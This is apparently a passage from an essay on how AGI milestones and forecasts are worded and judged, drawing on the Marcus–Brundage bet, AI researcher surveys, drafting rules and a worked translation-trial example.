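Marcus and Brundage eased the requirements for the tenth task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the original wording. The proofs may now rely only on theorems that are already in formal libraries, or that the AI can connect to those libraries with a limited amount of extra reading. They have not yet set that limit, which is written as "N [TBA]" pages. The AI must convert 20 out of 20 papers correctly. A system that gets each paper right 95% of the time would have only a 36% chance of a perfect score, so an AI that most mathematicians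 would find extremely useful could fail. Even so, according to the AGI Society, Astra has already formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, which is much harder than formalising an ordinary published paper.

Marcus and Brundage describe four of the ten tasks as things you might expect of ordinary adults, two as requiring experts, and four as pushing the limits of the most proficient people. Brundage needs eight to win, so at least two must come from the last four. If the judges grant him the first six tasks and the proofs, his eighth would have to be a great book, a great screenplay or a great discovery, and the discovery seems the most likely.

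The result may therefore depend on what "paradigm-shifting" means, which the two men left to the judges. Even OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof may not qualify, because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics and a proof can answer a question without changing how scientists work.

Marcus's view of the current score differs greatly from the score in the table. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes his forecast that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. According to gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus said in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. This may be true if success requires a formal demonstration of the whole task, including the "almost any" and "reliably" conditions. But the bet is about feasibility, so the lack of a demonstration doesn't settle much.

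### AGI, or something stronger?

One reader commented under the bet that hardly anyone can write a Pulitzer-calibre book or make a Nobel-calibre discovery, so an AI that did either would show much more than AGI. He added that Marcus had probably got a good deal. Forrester complained similarly in September 2026 that several of the tasks "look more like superintelligence than AGI".

They are right about the last four. No living person could do eight of these ten tasks to the required standard, and people are the usual example of general intelligence. Marcus and Brundage said openly that the tasks came from two earlier lists, one for AGI and one for intelligence on a par with leading humans. They had also removed the physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the bet wouldn't depend on progress in hardware. In that respect the bet is easier than some definitions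 of AGI.

The two bettors agreed that eight successes would be "strong evidence" of generality, but not that seven would show its absence. When Marcus answered Huang with the ten tasks, he treated failure at them as evidence against generality, which the bet doesn't support. If an AI completes only the first six tasks and the proofs, seven in all, and never writes a great novel, Marcus will win the money, but he'd be wrong to cite the win as proof that the AI isn't general.

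### What the three arrangements could withstand

The condition about Montezuma's Revenge is the clearest of these, because anyone with a recording can count the rooms and the hours. It is also among the least informative about general intelligence in 2026. The game was a reasonable choice in 2020 because it gives very few rewards, and programs that learned well from frequent rewards had failed at it. Since then, AI has become far more general without anyone needing to solve the game. The tasks in the wager are much closer to what people mean by intelligence, but two honest judges could easily disagree about whether a screenplay qualifies.

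Metaculus's administrators had no stake in the answer, so they could choose the stricter reading of the Turing criterion without anyone suspecting that they would profit from the delay. The tougher question gives interested parties more of a say. One of its three routes to resolution, as Manifold reproduces them, is a "confident credible statement" by the system's developers, and another is a vote by the question's author and two experts he selects. After September 2026, resolution by the first route would depend heavily on what counts as "credible".

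Both men have promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so money matters little in the wager and their reputations matter more. Both must approve the judges, but the published terms don't say what happens if they can't agree. Kurzweil and Kapor had provided for this in 2002 by letting the Long Now Foundation choose the third member of their committee.

OpenAI and Microsoft had the most at stake and the most legal support, but the terms of their milestone stayed unchanged for the shortest time. The companies could change the judge or the definition, or drop both, whenever they agreed to, and they did so without telling the public what definition they had been using.

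## How to word a milestone before the result is known

A careful reader could have found most of the gaps in the Metaculus question, the Marcus–Brundage wager and OpenAI's contract before there was any result. The best time to look for such gaps is during drafting, when nobody knows whom a change would help. The effort seems worthwhile, because AI researchers in surveys have given predictions decades apart for two descriptions of nearly the same event.

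### Two descriptions of full automation

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 1,714 of them gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". For "full automation of labor", the point when someone could build machines to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people, 774 gave dates. Respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions.

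Jobs consist largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The date for jobs should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds of the survey it was much later:

| Survey | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
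| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap first appeared among the 352 researchers surveyed for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and nobody has explained it. One possible reason is that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations also came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and picturing a robot surgeon may make automation seem further off. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggest in their preprint that some people took the occupations question to be about adoption, despite the instruction not to.

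At least one later publication made that mistake. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that the 2116 estimate requires "economic deployment" as well as capability. Language models drafted most of the report, and the mistake remained after people checked the facts.

The forecast also depended on the form of the answer. Some respondents named the year by which they would give machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving, and their combined forecast was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and the 50% point in their forecast was 34 years away.

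Because of these differences, later graders can choose which forecast to use. If machines become able to do everything in 2080, one writer could say that AI researchers expected it 33 years too early, and another that they expected it 36 years too late.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the answers to a 2024 round as "sooner than we thought". A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), worded its milestone much more precisely. In April and May 2026, its panel answered questions about a commercially available AI system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost at most five times as much as the human labour. The panel itself decides by majority vote whether the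 milestone has been reached.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, expected this in 2050. That implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so "AGI by 2050" would overstate the forecast. A footnote on the same page describes the standard as beating "the top human performance", which is much harder than beating the 90th percentile. Even a careful definition can change when its own authors summarise it, so the summary needs as much checking as the full definition.

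### The clairvoyance test

Forecasters check their wording with the *clairvoyance test*, which involves an imaginary clairvoyant who can look up any fact about the future but can't ask the author what a sentence meant. The wording passes if she can settle the question without using her own judgement.

A milestone passes the clairvoyant test if someone who could see the future would be able to say definitively whether it had been reached. "By 2020 a computer will translate news articles as well as a human" fails. If a program scored 84, a student 82 and a professional 90, the clairvoyant wouldn't know which human to compare it with. "Pulitzer-calibre" also fails, because she could read the book and still not know whether it qualified. Exploring all 24 rooms of a game within 100 hours passes, because she could count the rooms and the hours.

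A milestone worded with "could" or "feasible" can be impossible to check. The AI Impacts survey called a task feasible if a top laboratory could manage it within a year "if they chose to". If no laboratory tries, no future event will show whether it would have succeeded. The Marcus–Brundage wager has this problem too, but Metaculus's Atari game milestone has the opposite one, because an ability doesn't count until someone demonstrates it. Anyone wording a milestone has to accept one of these problems, and should choose deliberately between them.

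A question can also pass the test and still be useless, because real judges are not clairvoyant. A clairvoyant would know how many SAT exams were in a model's training data, but Metaculus's administrators have no way to find out. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had an expert check 100 forecasting questions that their AI system had written. Three had to be thrown out because the data weren't available. A government shutdown had stopped the collection of one set of figures, and the permitted sources didn't publish the other two. So whoever writes the question should also ask where an ordinary person would look up the answer.

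### Seven drafting rules

Each of these rules guards mainly against one of the ways in which verdicts change:

| Rule | Guards against |
|---|---|
| Name one system and say whether the public must be able to use it | pooled systems |
| Fix the harness, tools, time and number of attempts | changed conditions |
| Say who the humans are and what they may use | weaker comparison |
| Require the whole task, and state what it consists of | narrowed scope |
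| Set a deadline, with no credit afterwards | late credit |
| Name a judge who may apply only the written criteria, and a fallback for every source | raised bar |
| Write down what a pass and a failure would each show | widened conclusion |

A milestone can combine the results of several systems if its wording says so. The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked when machines would "collectively" beat the median person paid to do a task, on more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. That is a sensible question about the economy, and "collectively" makes clear that it isn't about a single program. Whether a model has been released also matters, because laboratories have models that outsiders can't test.

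Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until someone states the tasks, how often each occurs, how to measure performance, and what computing, memory, practice, time and tools the system may use. Much the same is true of more modest claims. In the invented translation trial, system A scored 90 on short reports and 78 on long articles, while students scored 82 on both. If a fraction *p* of the texts are short, system A averages 78 + 12*p*, which beats the students only when *p* is more than a third. Someone who sets the mix after seeing the scores can therefore decide whether system A beats the students.

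The human comparison needs a date as well as a job title. A translator in 2030 may have far better software than one in 2025, so "as good as a professional" becomes harder to satisfy every year unless the author fixes the year or the tools. The comparison also needs a skill level. The AI Impacts survey compares machine translation with a fluent amateur, who is much easier to match than a professional. The checklist by Wei and colleagues covers the details of measuring a human baseline.

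A deadline should specify whether the system must be released, the test run, or the result published by that date, since months can pass between these steps.

When a milestone's wording names a judge, people forecast the judge's verdict rather than the event itself. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of existing by 2040. She expects a panel to recognise it 90% of the time if it exists, and to announce it wrongly 15% of the time if it doesn't. Her forecast that the panel will announce AGI should be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15, or 30%. The Forecasting Research Institute's 80% is also a forecast of a verdict, so it isn't quite the chance that AGI will exist. Naming a judge is still worthwhile, because the judge can reject a critic's later demand that a program translate poetry when the milestone was translating news.

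The last rule applies to critics as much as to claimants. A critic who thinks a pass would show very little should say so before the result is known, when doing so loses the critic nothing and can't look like an excuse.

### The translation prediction, rewritten

Here is what the author of the invented prediction could have written in 2010. The short version is "By the end of 2020, one publicly available program will translate German news into English about as well as professional translators." The full criteria are:

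1. System: on 1 December 2020 the panel picks the publicly available program that does best on 50 practice articles. The program may contain several models if it chooses between them without help. Nobody may change it after that date.
2. Task: the panel draws 400 articles that five listed newspapers and agencies published in German in the first week of December. Half are agency reports of under 300 words and half are political pieces of over 1,000. Every article counts.
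3. Humans: ten professionals, each with at least five years of paid news translation, translate 40 articles apiece, 20 of each kind. They may use dictionaries and the web but not machine translation.
4. Conditions: each side submits one version of each article. The program gets an hour per article and no human help.
5. Marking: three bilingual editors read each whole article with both translations, without knowing which is which, and score them out of 100 using an attached guide. For each kind of article, the panel subtracts the professionals' average from the program's. The program passes if the 95% confidence interval for this difference lies wholly above −3 for both kinds.
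6. Date: both sides hand in their translations by midnight UTC on 31 December 2020. Marking may follow, but later translations don't count.
7. Judge: the author and a named sceptic each appoint one panel member, and those two appoint a third. If they can't agree within 30 days, the head of a named translators' association chooses. A reserve list replaces any newspaper that has closed. If the panel can't hold the trial, the prediction is void. The panel publishes its reasons.
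8. Meaning: a pass shows that editors find the program's translations of German news about as good as professionals'. It doesn't show that the program understands German or can translate novels. A failure shows that the best public program of December 2020 fell short at this task, not that machines can't do it.

The fifth item reverses a weakness in Microsoft's definition of parity, which made passing easier in a small trial. Under the fifth item, uncertainty counts against the program. Suppose the gap between the two translations' scores varies from article to article with a standard deviation of 10 points. A program exactly as good as the professionals would pass about 98% of the time with 400 articles, but only 72% of the time with 200. A program that was three points worse on either kind of article would have at most about a 2.5% chance of passing. The developer therefore has a reason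 to want a bigger trial. The three-point margin is arbitrary, but it was chosen before anyone knew the scores.

### Three awkward results

Before publishing, the author should invent some results that are hard to judge and see whether the criteria settle them.

Suppose a company joins rival systems A and B into one product that automatically sends short reports to A and long articles to B, and the product ties with the professionals on both. It passes, although it resembles pooling, because the first item allows several models in one program. Adding up the two rivals' separate results would still not count.

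In the second case, a program passes on both kinds of article, and then a reader notices that it dropped a "not" and reversed the meaning in six of the 400. The professionals made this mistake once, and the marking guide deducts only two points for it. The program has still passed, because the panel cannot re-mark the translations under a new guide. The panel can write in its reasons that the guide gave accuracy too little weight, and recommend a harsher one for the next trial.

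Third, two of the professionals fall ill and hand in 15 articles each on 4 January. The sixth item excludes late translations, which contradicts the second item's rule that every article counts. The panel could compare the other 370 articles or declare the trial void, and the criteria don't specify which. One repair is to drop an article from both sides if its human translation is late, as long as at least 180 of each kind remain. Nobody would object to this clause in 2010, but in January 2021 one side would know that it was about to lose and might object.

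### Trial grading

Authors are bad at spotting ambiguities in their own wording because they know what they meant. A better check is to give the criteria and perhaps 20 invented results to people who had no part in the drafting, and have each person decide alone which results pass.

Suppose two readers agree on 16 of the 20 results, or 80%. If each of them passed 14, they would be expected to agree on 58% by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here gives (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. With only 20 results, this kappa is a rough estimate, and the four disputed cases are more useful than the score. After fixing the wording, the author needs new readers, because the first ones have probably heard the author explain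 it.

Bosse and colleagues did something similar on a large scale, but with real results and questions mostly about politics, economics and world events. Their system drafted 14,073 questions and kept 1,499 after AI reviewers checked them for ambiguity and other faults. When the answers were due, three AI graders still disagreed on 131 of them (about 9%). From the expert's sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions had no valid answer, compared with about 8% of Metaculus's.

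Their experiment also shows that agreement among graders can mislead. The three graders were copies of one model, Gemini 3 Pro, and together they would have thrown out none of the 1,499 questions, although the expert rejected three in a sample of 100. Two copies with identical instructions disagreed with each other on 70 questions, while a copy with different instructions disagreed with each of them on at least 100. Trial readers should therefore differ from each other, and ideally include one person who hopes the milestone will be met and one who hopes it won't. Checking a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, far less effort than people have put into arguing about Eugene Goostman.

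### Limits of careful wording

A precise condition can be met in a way that nobody cares about. Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that prediction markets are always "gaming resolution criteria". The rewritten translation prediction can be gamed too. Fresh articles prevent a program from memorising the answers, but a developer who has read the marking guide can still train the program to please the editors, and a missing "not" loses almost no marks under that guide.

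Popular tests also become less useful over time. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach saturation within two years of release, and that researchers have found material from many widely used ones in models' training data. They recommend that organisations outside the leading laboratories run the tests, add new questions often and keep some questions strictly private. But outsiders can't check private questions. One compromise is to publish the rules and some practice items beforehand, and the real items once the test is over.

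Good wording doesn't make a forecast accurate, but it leaves forecasters very little room to claim afterwards that they were nearly right. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave AI an even chance of being able to solve long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave only a 5% chance of AI solving one that year, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September.

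Sometimes the standard should change. Aguilera Briones proposes that a revised standard should carry a version number, let earlier results still be read under the old rules, and apply only to results that nobody knows yet. Under that rule, the panel can adopt a stricter marking guide for the next translation trial but can't revoke the first pass. The developers of the ARC benchmarks justified their second version publicly, but Aguilera Briones still gives the benchmarks only partial credit for stability because scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

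### Indicators, panels and double verdicts

Sarma and colleagues recommend watching several imperfect indicators, such as how long a task AI can finish alone and how it performs on private benchmarks, rather than relying on one test. This suits a government that wants early warning, since a trick that raises the score on one test probably won't work on all of them. It is less useful for deciding whether a milestone has been reached, because each side will cite the indicators that support its view unless someone fixes a counting rule beforehand, as Marcus and Brundage did by requiring success on eight tasks out of ten.

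A panel can deal with events that no author foresaw, such as the two sick translators. If it has to publish its reasons, outsiders can see whether it has invented a requirement or treated two laboratories differently. OpenAI and Microsoft never published the definition their expert panel was to apply, so the panel's reasons might have been the public's only way to learn it. But panels are slow and expensive, and people who forecast a panel's verdict have to predict how its members will judge as well as how the technology will develop.

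The easiest remedy is to give separate verdicts on letter and spirit. For the program that dropped its negations, the panel could write "Letter: pass. Spirit: doubtful, because it reversed the meaning of six articles." The verdict on the letter determines any payment. Each side may quote only the verdict it prefers. The statement of meaning in the eighth item helps, because it lets the panel judge spirit against a purpose that the author wrote down in 2010, instead of one that a grader imagines in 2021.

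For most public predictions, written criteria and a double verdict are probably enough. A panel is worth convening when a contract or a law depends on whether the milestone was reached.

### A framework for AGI claims

Aguilera Briones's framework, called DAF-AGI, checks definitions of AGI before anyone applies them. It asks whether competent people could run the test and agree on the outcome, and whether the definition requires breadth. It also asks whether the definition says if the AI must set its own goals, whether it specifies the comparison, and whether the rule keeps its meaning over time. Each answer is low, partial or high:

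| Definition | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear comparison | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats people at most mental tasks | partial | low | low | low | low |
| OpenAI's charter | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| *Levels of AGI* | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| Ten mental abilities (2025) | high | high | partial | high | partial |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | high | high | partial | high | partial |

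The framework rightly gives no total score, because a precise comparison can't make up for a missing requirement of breadth. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who can revise it, who certifies that it has been met, who can check or appeal that decision, and who benefits. This audit is the framework's most useful part, because a laboratory can write an excellent definition and still be the wrong organisation to announce that its own product meets it.

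The framework guards well against weaker comparisons, narrowed scope and standards that change after a result. Its five questions don't cover deadlines, because definitions don't have any, or whether several systems may share the credit. More seriously, they don't cover the tools, time or attempts allowed. Aguilera Briones rates Chollet's approach "high" for testability because of ARC-AGI-2. On the next version, Astra scored 62.7% or 98.6% depending on the harness, so competent people could run the same test and still disagree about the outcome. Anyone who uses the framework should add a question about test conditions.

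A high mark also doesn't mean a definition measures intelligence. The paper itself warns that tests designed for people may measure something else in machines.

Aguilera Briones, who gave all the marks, acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other raters would agree. The paper explains its rules and reasons in enough detail that two independent raters could each fill in the table's 25 cells and compare answers. Until somebody does this, the framework is a good checklist for people drafting a definition but a weak basis for certifying that AGI has or hasn't arrived.
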